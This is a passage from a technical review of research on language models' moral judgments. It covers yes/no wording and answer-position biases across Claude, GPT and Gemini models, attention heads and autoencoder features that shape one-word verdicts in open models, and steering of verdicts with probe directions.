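| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
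| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

By this measure, four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. But for every model and every English rewording, fewer replies favored the first option than in the neutral version. A pull toward "no" could explain this drop for the plain question but not for the "disagree" question. The neutral version may have inflated support for the first option, perhaps because of its position. Braun's data show that the form of a question changes many answers, but this design can't show whether the cause is the word, its position or the verdict it expresses.

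### Separating the word from its position

Huang designed an experiment to separate these causes. It used 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide, ransom and tyrannicide, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered them in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the researcher requested. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18. The whole experiment had 1,353,104 trials.

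Huang counted sampled replies instead of reading token probabilities. In the two open models where both methods could be compared, a Qwen and a Nemotron, reply frequencies closely matched the probabilities at the answer position. A one-token reading of the same prompts should therefore show much the same biases.

In each dilemma, one course of action has the better balance of costs and benefits. Let p₊ be the share of replies that favor this course when "yes" expresses it, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the share that favor the same course when "no" expresses it, as in "Do you oppose?". Two simple formulas then separate the judgment from the bias:

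stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

If p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.3, the stance is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, so the model favors the course only slightly. The bias is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This model says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes. A researcher who asked only the first question would report strong approval, and one who asked only the second would report strong opposition. If p₊ and p₋ were both 0.55, the stance would still be 0.1, but the bias would be zero and both researchers would find slight approval.

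Reversing the question does not yet show where the bias comes from. If the prompt always ends in "yes or no", the word "yes" is always printed first. A model that favors the second option would then look as if it favored the word "no". Huang therefore also swapped the printed order, which gives four versions:

| Question | Printed options | Reply that favors the course | Position of that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
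| Do you approve? | yes or no | yes | first |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no | second |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes | second |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | no | first |

The difference between the first two rows is the word effect plus the position effect, and the difference between the last two is the word effect minus the position effect. The average of the two differences is therefore the word effect, and half the gap between them is the position effect.

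Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had the largest bias of any configuration. With "yes" printed first, its contrast was −0.91, where −1 would mean always answering "no" to both questions, and it said "no" about 95% of the time on average. Huang attributes −0.70 of the contrast to the word and −0.21 to the position. This implies a contrast of about −0.48 when "no" comes first, so swapping the order removes nearly half of the apparent bias without changing the part due to the word.

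These figures rest on incomplete data because Sonnet 4.5 often did not give a bare "yes" or "no". All four versions had usable replies in only 42.6% of the planned comparisons. The gaps were not random, since 44% of the replies to the "oppose" questions were unusable when "no" came first, compared with under 2% when "yes" came first. The large overall pull toward "no" is hard to doubt, but it is less certain exactly how much comes from the word itself and how much from its position.

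### Could "no" to both questions be reasonable?

An undecided person can answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" without contradiction. If Sonnet 4.5 was neutral about these dilemmas, its −0.91 would reflect that neutrality rather than a bias.

Two results are evidence against the idea that Sonnet 4.5 rejected both questions because it was neutral. First, its tendency to reject whatever the question asked nearly disappeared with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, though it then favored certain labels. A neutral respondent should have kept rejecting both questions under any labels. Second, GPT-5.4 mini was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but the word effect in its answers was almost zero.

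A version of the experiment closer to the original study gives better evidence. Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with paired questions, one about each of two complementary actions. Answering "no" to both now means taking neither action, so neutrality is no longer a sensible explanation. Sonnet 4.5's contrast still moved from −0.91 to −0.96, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.94. For at least these two models, the bias that Cheung and colleagues reported is real, and the approve/oppose questions understate it.

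### A pull toward affirming, whatever the label

Swapping the printed order of the answers separates a preference for a word from a preference for its position. But a preference for the word "yes" would still look the same as a preference for affirming, because "yes" always affirms what a yes/no question asks.

Huang separated these by using meaningless labels. A prompt might assign "A" to yes and "B" to no. Other versions reverse that assignment, swap the printed order, or replace "approve" with "oppose", making eight combinations. Across them, "A" stands for "yes" as often as for "no", and "yes" and "no" each come first half the time, so a preference for a letter or a position cancels out. A coherent respondent answers "yes" half the time, because anyone who says "yes" to "approve" should say "no" to "oppose".

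GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, scored +0.42 on this measure, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time. Its ordinary yes/no contrast was only −0.08, so a researcher who reversed the question and balanced the printed order would have found almost no bias.

| Model, reasoning off | Yes/no contrast | Word | Position | Affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
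| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The result for Luna doesn't depend on the letters used as labels. It was +0.38 with the labels 1 and 2, +0.39 with plus and minus signs, and +0.36 with the Chinese words for yes and no. Sonnet 5 was less consistent, at +0.25 with numbers and −0.10 with plus and minus signs. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) also found that changing labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered moral answers, so agreement across several label sets is useful evidence.

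Luna's pull toward affirming depends on how the question is reversed. With the paired questions about complementary actions, it fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). The ordinary yes/no contrast moved from −0.08 to −0.35, a clear bias toward "no". The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose", not a general inclination to say yes.

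Huang's claim that the yes/no contrast hides the pull toward affirming is also uncertain, because the two measurements come from different prompts. For the yes/no version to hide that pull, Luna would need a roughly equal pull toward the word "no" to offset it. With Chinese yes and no words as labels, however, Luna's pull toward either word was only 0.02. Luna may behave differently when it has to translate its answer into a label. Either way, passing a balanced yes/no test does not show that a model will answer coherently in another format.

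The table also shows that no single correction would work for all models, since Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily toward "no" and Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes". Comparing these two models on only one phrasing would partly measure this difference in bias and could rank them in the wrong order.

### Why close calls show the most bias

The bias was stronger in some dilemmas than in others. To find out which, Huang measured each model's stance without yes/no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was on four numerical scales, in several wordings and with the ends of the scales in both orders. Huang averaged the 24 versions to get a stance, θ, from −1 to +1. Rewording changed these ratings much less than it changed yes/no answers. Depending on the model, the typical spread from rewording was 0.10 to 0.21, while stances on the different dilemmas covered between 1.35 and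 1.98 of the scale's two units.

When θ was far from zero, a model usually chose the same course in both directions of the question. Near zero, the two answers came apart. Huang described this pattern with an S-shaped curve:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m) / s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m) / s))

Here m is the effect of the wording, measured in the same units as the stance, and s describes how gradually the answers change from one course of action to the other. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces a nearly unanimous verdict.

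For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off, the fitted values for the word effect are m = −0.111 and s = 0.199. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the formulas give p₊ = 0.36 and p₋ = 0.64, a bias of about −0.27. At θ = −0.8, close to its rating in a dilemma named "Robin Hood", they give 0.01 and 0.03, a bias of −0.02. The word effect is the same in both cases, but it barely changes the answer in the second because the model rejects the course of action so firmly.

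Wording, like the order of options, matters most in close calls. A test with only obvious wrongs could therefore miss this bias in a model whose answers to hard cases change with the wording.

A small average bias can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word effect, which is fairly good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fit suggests that its small average combines two opposing effects. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning answered so decisively that the data could not show how susceptible it was to the bias.

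### What reasoning changed

Requesting more reasoning is an obvious way to try to reduce the yes-no bias, but the models often did no reasoning when asked. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of trials and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. In another configuration, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 tokens but typically used seven. Researchers who report only the requested setting might therefore conclude that reasoning makes no difference, even though the model did not reason.

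The next table compares each model's yes/no contrast with reasoning off and at the highest reasoning setting used for that model in Huang's main experiment. The last column gives the median number of reasoning tokens at the highest setting.

| Model | Reasoning off | Most reasoning | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 | 476 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 | 639 |
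| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 191 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 656 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.11 | 229 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 | 65 |

The largest biases shrank a lot with reasoning, which suggests that they come partly from answering immediately. Some bias remained, and GPT-5.4 mini's grew. Its contrast was +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, both larger than with no reasoning.

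In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning shrank the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect at about −0.15. Many replies in the reasoning condition failed a strict formatting rule because the model put its answer in emphasis marks. When Huang also accepted those replies, the position effect still shrank and the word effect still showed no clear change.

Luna's pull toward affirming, measured with letters, fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Its ordinary contrast suggests that reasoning had no effect, so an evaluator using only the yes/no test would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

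### Letting the model state its decision

If the answer words cause much of the trouble, another remedy is to leave them out. Huang gave 21 of the 23 configurations the same dilemmas with instructions such as "You must decide. What would you do?" and told them to name a single course of action in their own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then labeled each answer as favoring one course, favoring the other or committing to neither.

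The models rarely hedged, though they could have. Both transcribers found a commitment to the same course of action in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one transcriber found a commitment and the other found none.

Agreement between two language models could reflect a shared mistake, so Huang also labelled 120 answers without seeing the models' labels. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases. Huang agreed with the Claude transcriber on 88% of the answers and with the GPT transcriber on 78%. Nearly all the disagreements were again about whether an answer committed to either course of action. Reversing the order in which the transcribers saw the two courses never switched a verdict from one to the other, so the yes-no bias had not simply moved from the answering model to the transcribing model.

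The written decisions also correlated strongly with the graded ratings. Huang calculated the correlation across the dilemmas for each configuration, and the median was 0.87 and the lowest 0.77. The median correlation between the written decisions and the yes/no stance z was also 0.87. The three methods agree despite their different formats, which is good evidence that the models have a fairly stable stance on these dilemmas and that researchers can measure it.

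Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option in a dilemma about Rwanda as almost completely acceptable (+0.99), while the other models averaged about −0.67. It also chose the sacrificial action in its written answers to such dilemmas. The agreement between methods therefore isn't due only to all models giving the same conventional answers.

Averaging the two directions of a yes/no question works less well when the bias is extreme. If a model says "no" 95% of the time, its answers vary little, so its view is hard to recover from them. In Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, written decisions correlated at 0.84 with the ratings but only 0.70 with the yes/no stance, the lowest value of any configuration.

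A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. It shows only that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, and would not reveal whether written answers leaned slightly more toward one course in every dilemma. The models committed to a decision so often because the instructions demanded one. Their high rate of commitment does not show whether they would volunteer a decision when someone merely describes a problem.

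### How far the results reach

All the dilemmas in the main experiment are familiar types, and the models' training data may include the published ones. Each contrast uses at most 18 dilemmas, which come from only 12 different stories because several stories appear in more than one version. The evidence is therefore narrower than 1.35 million trials might suggest. More repetitions measure the answer to each dilemma more precisely, but they don't show how a model would respond to other moral problems.

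Huang tested Haiku 4.5 on ten further dilemmas, including five about AI written for the study. Before looking at any yes/no answers, Huang used the curves fitted to the first set to predict the average biases. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the measured effect was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32, though reusing the average from the first set would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The bias carries over to new dilemmas in this one model, but the curves are not accurate enough to correct individual verdicts.

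The measurements can also go out of date without any announced change to the model. Over seven weeks, one measure of the position effect in Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 under the same model name, while a matching measure of the yes/no contrast stayed at −0.27. The model also began to give refusals on the two vet dilemmas in that period.

Finally, the study is entirely behavioral. Changing the prompt can separate the effect of a word from the effect of a position, but it doesn't show which computations produce either effect. The same parts of a model might produce both the moral judgment and the preference for "no", or different parts might produce them, with the two combining only at the answer token.

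## Attention heads that move a one-word moral verdict

To find out which parts of a model produce a verdict, researchers have to change the model's internal activity, whereas Huang changed only the prompts. Liga and Yu (2025) did this in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 284 minimal pairs such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They nudged individual neurons at the last token and measured the logit difference between words such as "acceptable" and words such as "wrong". Nudging five neurons in each of two late layers shifted all 284 verdicts in the intended direction, and the opposite nudge shifted them back.

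The steering result is less impressive than it sounds. A shift counted once the logit difference moved by 0.039, enough to take a verdict from 50% to 51%. The researchers also gave each neuron a small test nudge and reversed its sign if the verdict moved the wrong way, so the method partly determined the direction of the shift. Steering left the text unchanged for control prompts about matters like the weather and the capital of France. That doesn't show that steering acts on morality in particular, because it might affect any judgment that something is good or bad.

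Liga and colleagues designed their larger 2026 study around this problem. It covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow requests), for a total of 14. They have between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters.

### What a "moral" head could respond to

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, requires judging someone's conduct by a norm (as a prompt about bad manners would), and contains the word "morally". An attention head that moves the answer could be responding to any of these.

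If a head responds to moral content, it should affect the verdict on a theft more than the verdict on a rude remark. If it serves every kind of norm, it should affect both equally. If it responds to the word "morally," it should have no effect when that word is removed. A study that uses only moral prompts ending in "is morally" can't distinguish these possibilities.

Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs about several kinds of norm, and some in which nobody's conduct is at issue:

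| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
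| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The researchers call the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs "normative" for short, although moral pairs involve a norm too. The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same length, so they can copy activity from one version to the other position by position. Moral and normative pairs use the same sentence templates.

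A pair about rudeness would be a poor control if people saw it as a moral matter. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 candidate pairs. They chose the better version, said whether the phrase judged anyone's conduct, and scored from 0 to 3 how much each of the five standards mattered. The 227 pairs that were kept were those where at least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended better version and kind of standard. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones.

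Every pair appeared with and without the word "morally", the study's "cue". Each prompt began with the priming sentences about the beach and the flat tire, then gave the phrase, then ended with "is morally" or just "is". The score used the 14 positive and 14 negative words described earlier. The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's. If comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking the child scores −0.3, the gap is 0.8.

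### Measuring a head by its share

A head's effect on a pair is how far the worse version's score moves when researchers patch in that head's output from the better version.

Liga and colleagues looked for heads with larger effects on moral pairs than on controls, using an earlier set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, which, taken at face value, would make most of the model's heads moral.

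Nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs than on the descriptive controls, 2.25 times as large on average. But the descriptive controls ended in phrases like "is typically" and used their own answer words, so this comparison mixed several differences together. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer words, the average ratio fell to 1.03.

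To correct for such overall differences in size, the researchers divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair, ignoring signs:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| over all heads.

An invented model with three heads shows what this does:

| | Effect, descriptive pair | Effect, moral pair | Ratio of effects | Share, descriptive pair | Share, moral pair | Ratio of shares |
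|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2 | 37.5% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Head 3 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 2 | 37.5% | 30% | 0.8 |

All three heads look moral when judged by their raw effects. The absolute effects total 0.08 on the descriptive pair and 0.20 on the moral pair. When each head's effect is divided by the total for that pair, only head 1 has a larger share on the moral pair. The correction made a similar difference in the real models. The head that stood out most in Llama-3.2-1B had 4.64 times as much raw effect on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs, but only 2.41 times the share.

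Shares show only how the effect is divided among heads, so they would stay the same if every head mattered twice as much for moral pairs. They also don't add up to the verdict, because the researchers patched each head while all the others were running normally.

For the main test, Liga and colleagues chose the ten heads in each model whose effects on the earlier moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the controls, then tested them on the 227 new pairs. Reusing the earlier pairs would have exaggerated the difference between the heads' effects on moral pairs and on controls, since some heads would have been chosen partly by luck.

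### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The researchers divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on normative pairs. A ratio of 1 means that the heads play an equal part in both kinds of judgment. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided would mean no meaningful preference for moral content before they ran the models on these pairs.

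Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they are not detectors of that word either. The results are consistent with one set of heads serving every kind of norm.

The evidence is weaker for any single model. The model's interval lay entirely within the 0.8 to 1.25 band for 8 of the 14 models with the cue and for 5 without it. No model's interval lay entirely above the band. The heads also leaned slightly toward moral pairs when "is morally" appeared without the priming sentences, with a ratio of 1.12. The ratio was 1.08 with "is socially", so only part of this lean seems to depend on a moral word.

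The first ten heads might have been the wrong ones, so the researchers chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the cue, these heads had a moral-to-normative ratio of 1.04, which means that even heads chosen on moral pairs showed almost no preference for them. Heads chosen on normative pairs in the same way had a normative-to-moral ratio of 1.01.

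It is less clear that the heads are specific to norms. Their share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but this doesn't show that they specialize in judging conduct, because the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and no one's conduct is judged. Without the cue, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative pairs. They seem to contribute to good-or-bad judgments generally, though less to judgments about things. Language models, not the five annotators, checked the added pairs.

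### How much of the verdict depends on the heads

To find out whether the models need these heads, Liga and colleagues ablated all ten, using their average output over many prompts.

With the cue, this removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the cue, it removed 18% and 21%. Random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average. The models therefore rely on these heads, at least as much for manners and prudence as for morality.

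However, most of the preference remains after ablation. Ten other heads, chosen for having the largest shares, removed a median of 41% with the cue, so the original ten are only part of the mechanism. The comparison with random heads was also less clear in 4 of the 14 models, where at least one of the 20 random sets did as much damage to moral verdicts. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, some random sets removed the entire gap, which suggests that these models are generally sensitive to this kind of ablation.

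With the cue, the ten heads' direct contribution to the logit difference was a median of 2.2%, so they affect the verdict mainly through later parts of the model. At the last token, they placed 28% of their attention on "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. This pattern was nearly identical for moral and normative pairs.

Since the researchers had written all the pairs themselves, they also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Ablating the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the average score difference between the two halves, depending on the prompt. Ablating random heads removed 1 to 3%.

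These percentages describe the strength of the verdicts better than their direction. With one prompt, a typical model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one 90% of the time before ablation and 86% after. With the other two prompts, the figure fell from 89% to 84% and from 93% to 87%. The models lost over a third of the difference in score but still ranked most pairs correctly. Because every ETHICS scenario involves a moral judgment, this test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

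### Features that respond to the word "morally"

The heads did not depend on the word "morally", but most of the sparse autoencoder features did. The researchers used 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models. In each, they had found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

They tested these features by adding "morally" to phrases where it makes no sense. On prompts such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", the features were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Removing "morally" from moral phrases reduced their activity to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. In the deeper layers, putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence barely raised their activity above the level with no cue. In those layers, ending the prompt with "ethically" produced about four fifths as much activity as ending it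 with "morally".

These features would have passed a simpler test in which only the moral prompts end in "morally", because they are then strongly active on moral prompts and nearly inactive on neutral ones. Shi's probe for rules and consequences had a similar weakness.

The autoencoders reconstruct each hidden state fairly well but capture little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, and that difference determines the gap. Liga and colleagues therefore treat the feature results as a description of what the autoencoders capture, and base their main causal claims on the heads.

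### What is specific to morality

The models still seem able to tell morality from manners. The researchers asked them to complete "[phrase] is a matter of" after five examples, and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice in 81 to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

This information has only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing a direction in the hidden state associated with moral words, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. The gap on other pairs fell less or not at all. In four Llama models, a few hundred neurons had a similar effect of 5 to 9%, but only without the cue.

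A probe could also identify the standard in 83% of cases from what the ten heads write into the hidden state, but it was just as accurate on the output of ten random heads. The information is present in many places, so finding it in these ten doesn't show that they handle moral cases differently.

The models sometimes judge carelessness more harshly when it endangers others, but the study didn't find a component that accounts for the difference. The researchers wrote 23 twin pairs in which the same carelessness endangers either someone else or only the person acting. One pair contrasts leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened with leaving one's own unfastened. The gap in verdicts was clearly larger when others were at risk in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and clearly smaller in none. Removing the neurons selected for moral content weakened both kinds of verdict about equally.

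### Other prompts and a choice between two options

In the main experiment, the prompts all encouraged a good-or-bad word, either through "morally" or through the priming sentences. Liga and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation with other prompts. Most of these tests used the logit difference. These are the medians for moral pairs:

| Prompt | Gap removed, ten heads | Gap removed, random heads | Models where the ten heads beat all 20 random sets |
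|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase + "is" | 24% | 3% | 13 of 14 |
| Phrase + "is socially" | 37% | 4% | 14 of 14 |
| "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 3% | 11 of 14 |
| Choice between options A and B | 24% | 5% | 6 of 14 |
| Control: which option contains a given word? | 7% | 5% | 3 of 14 |

When the prompt was only the phrase and "is", the 28 answer words together had 2 to 3% of the probability. The models still leaned toward the positive words for the better version in 94 to 97% of the pairs. The ten heads mattered almost as much as they did with the priming sentences, so the priming didn't create the mechanism.

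This result supports the heads' role in the verdict but raises a problem for the one-token reading, because the experiment doesn't show what the other 97% of continuations would have expressed or whether ablating the heads would have changed them.

The choice prompt used no evaluative words. It listed the two versions of a pair as options A and B and ended with "I choose Option". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a general preference for one letter canceled out. The models chose the better version in a median of 90% of the pairs. Ablating the ten heads removed 24% of the gap, but it removed more than ablating any of the random sets did in only 6 models on moral pairs and 7 on normative pairs. In two instruction-tuned models, the ablation widened the gap.

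A control question used the same layout but asked which option contained a particular word. In Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the ten heads also destroyed the ability to answer this question, so the results for these two models don't show that the heads are needed for judging. For moral pairs, that leaves both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and both versions of Qwen2.5-14B. In base Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ablation removed 44% of the gap in the moral choice and 15% of the gap in the control.

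These are also the four largest models in the study. Larger models may be more likely to use the same heads in both formats, but four models from two families are too few to establish that. The choice may also involve more than a moral verdict, since the model must match its preferred option to a letter. It could also prefer "inspecting the tent" because people inspect tents more often than they forget them.

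The result falls between "needed" and "not needed" by the researchers' criteria. They conclude that their findings hold for judgments expressed in evaluative words but only partly for choices. This restriction is substantial because many moral benchmarks use letters as answers.

### From one word to a written answer

Liga and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models raw text, without the chat format that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. They note that their results therefore describe how these models complete a sentence rather than how they answer in a conversation. They also state that they did not measure free-form judgments, explanations or behavior.

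Instruction tuning changed the heads' roles fairly little. The pattern of shares on moral pairs correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the base and tuned versions in six of the seven models, and at 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. But both versions were completing the same unfinished sentence, so the comparison can't show which heads matter when a user asks for advice and the reply starts with "It depends".

Researchers could test this directly by ablating the same ten heads while the model writes a paragraph, having people or a second model record the verdict, and checking whether the reasons changed. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) proposes a method suited to finding such heads, because it selects heads by their control over long responses. It argues that single tokens can capture narrow behaviors, such as the phrase "As an AI" in a refusal, but not those spread over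 a whole response, such as sycophancy. A moral answer may contain both kinds, since the verdict can fit in one word but the reasons and conditions can't.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected written answers but didn't intervene on the model. They gave it 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a platform that generates a description of what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a term such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", excluding misleading matches.

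About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in every group of prompts. The most active ethics-related neuron had a median rank of 3 among all listed neurons in variants of the trolley problem, where a person can sacrifice one life to save five, and 9 in the other prompts. Moral vocabulary in the prompt was not enough to produce a high rank. When the prompt asked the model to rank several moral values, the first ethics-related neuron was 78th.

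These ranks are hard to relate to the verdict. The study had no comparable prompts about non-moral matters, so 5% could be an ordinary figure. The recorded activity also covers both the prompt and the reply, so a neuron may have responded to moral words the model had just written. Dasdan and colleagues point out that a high rank doesn't show causal influence, and that a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't show that ethics plays a small role. Medical or legal knowledge may be part of a good moral judgment.

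The written answers are more informative here. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended not intervening, and 11 gave no definite recommendation. A yes/no reading would have assigned a verdict to those 11. The exact proportions are uncertain because there was only one response per prompt, but a third of the answers is too many to treat as noise in a yes/no verdict.

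### Whether a head keeps its role in another prompt

It would be natural to assume that heads needed for a one-word verdict do the same job in a longer answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives reasons to test this first. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding clock times. It separated four kinds of evidence about a head:

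- removing the head damages the model's answers
- a probe can read the task from the head's output
- restoring the head's original output repairs the damage in the same prompt
- copying the head's output into a different prompt makes the model perform the original task there

One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well on the first three tests when the task was adding or subtracting times. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Quirke then copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. None of the eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test in the study's main comparison transferred cleanly.

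For the moral heads, Liga and colleagues have evidence of the first two kinds, and they also patched between prompts that differ in only a few words. They showed that one direction in the hidden state, computed from normative pairs, shifts moral, normative and descriptive verdicts in all 14 models, so something about the judgment carries over from one subject to another. But that direction belongs to the hidden state as a whole, and every test of it ended in the same kind of one-word completion. Liga and colleagues did not copy a head's output from a sentence completion into a conversation.

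Quirke's results don't predict that such a transfer would fail. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, none of them moral, and didn't include open-ended writing. The method could also miss a state that does transfer. In one check, a known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

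## Steering a one-word verdict and testing the effect on written answers

The attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied contribute to judgments under every kind of norm. Shi looked for a narrower feature, a direction in the hidden state that separates moral questions about rules from those about consequences. Adding this direction changed the models' one-word verdicts. Shi didn't steer written answers, but other studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared the effects of steering on option letters and on open text, mostly for behaviors such as flattery and refusal.

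### Two directions for two kinds of question

Shi took everyday scenarios from three public collections and asked about them in two ways. Rule-framed questions follow the pattern "Given the social rule that …, is this action acceptable?" Consequence-framed questions typically begin "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". According to the collections' labels, the correct answer was "acceptable" for half of each kind and "unacceptable" for the other half. This made four groups, each with 180 training examples and 60 test examples.

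The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shi recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and trained two probes on it. One learned to tell rule-framed from consequence-framed questions, and the other learned to tell "acceptable" cases from "unacceptable" ones. A linear probe like these multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so its list of weights points in a direction along which the two classes differ. Shi had standardized the numbers before training. To get a direction that fits the original hidden state, Shi divided each weight by the standard deviation of its number and then set the length of the whole list to one:

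v = (w / σ) / ‖w / σ‖

The first probe gives a framing direction and the second a verdict direction. In Qwen, an example's position along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing of the question and 0.03 with the correct answer. Its position along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the correct answer and 0.02 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results. Shi concludes that the models don't place framing and verdict on a single scale from lenient to strict.

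The design made some of this separation likely. Each framing had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases, so information about the framing did not help predict acceptability, or vice versa. The correlations were also computed on the examples used to train the probes. Both probes classified all 240 test examples correctly.

The verdict probe scored perfectly, even though Qwen's own answers matched the labels on only 61% of the test examples. Either Qwen has the information and doesn't use it in its answers, or the wording of the examples reveals the label. Shi notes that the collection an example comes from partly predicts its framing, and similar clues may predict its label.

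### What steering did to the verdict

Shi steered the models at the last token of the prompt. Most tests on Qwen used layer 10 and a strength of 60. The hidden state at that layer has an average length of about 430, so the added vector is about 14% as long. Shi then measured the change in the logit difference.

Adding the framing direction raised the logit difference by 2.03 on rule-framed questions labelled acceptable and by 2.88 on those labelled unacceptable. Subtracting it from consequence-framed questions lowered the difference by 0.64 on those labelled acceptable and by 1.38 on those labelled unacceptable. Steering in any direction by the same amount would cause some of this change. At a strength of 40, the framing direction moved the logit difference by 1.72 on average, while two random directions moved it by 0.78 and 0.64.

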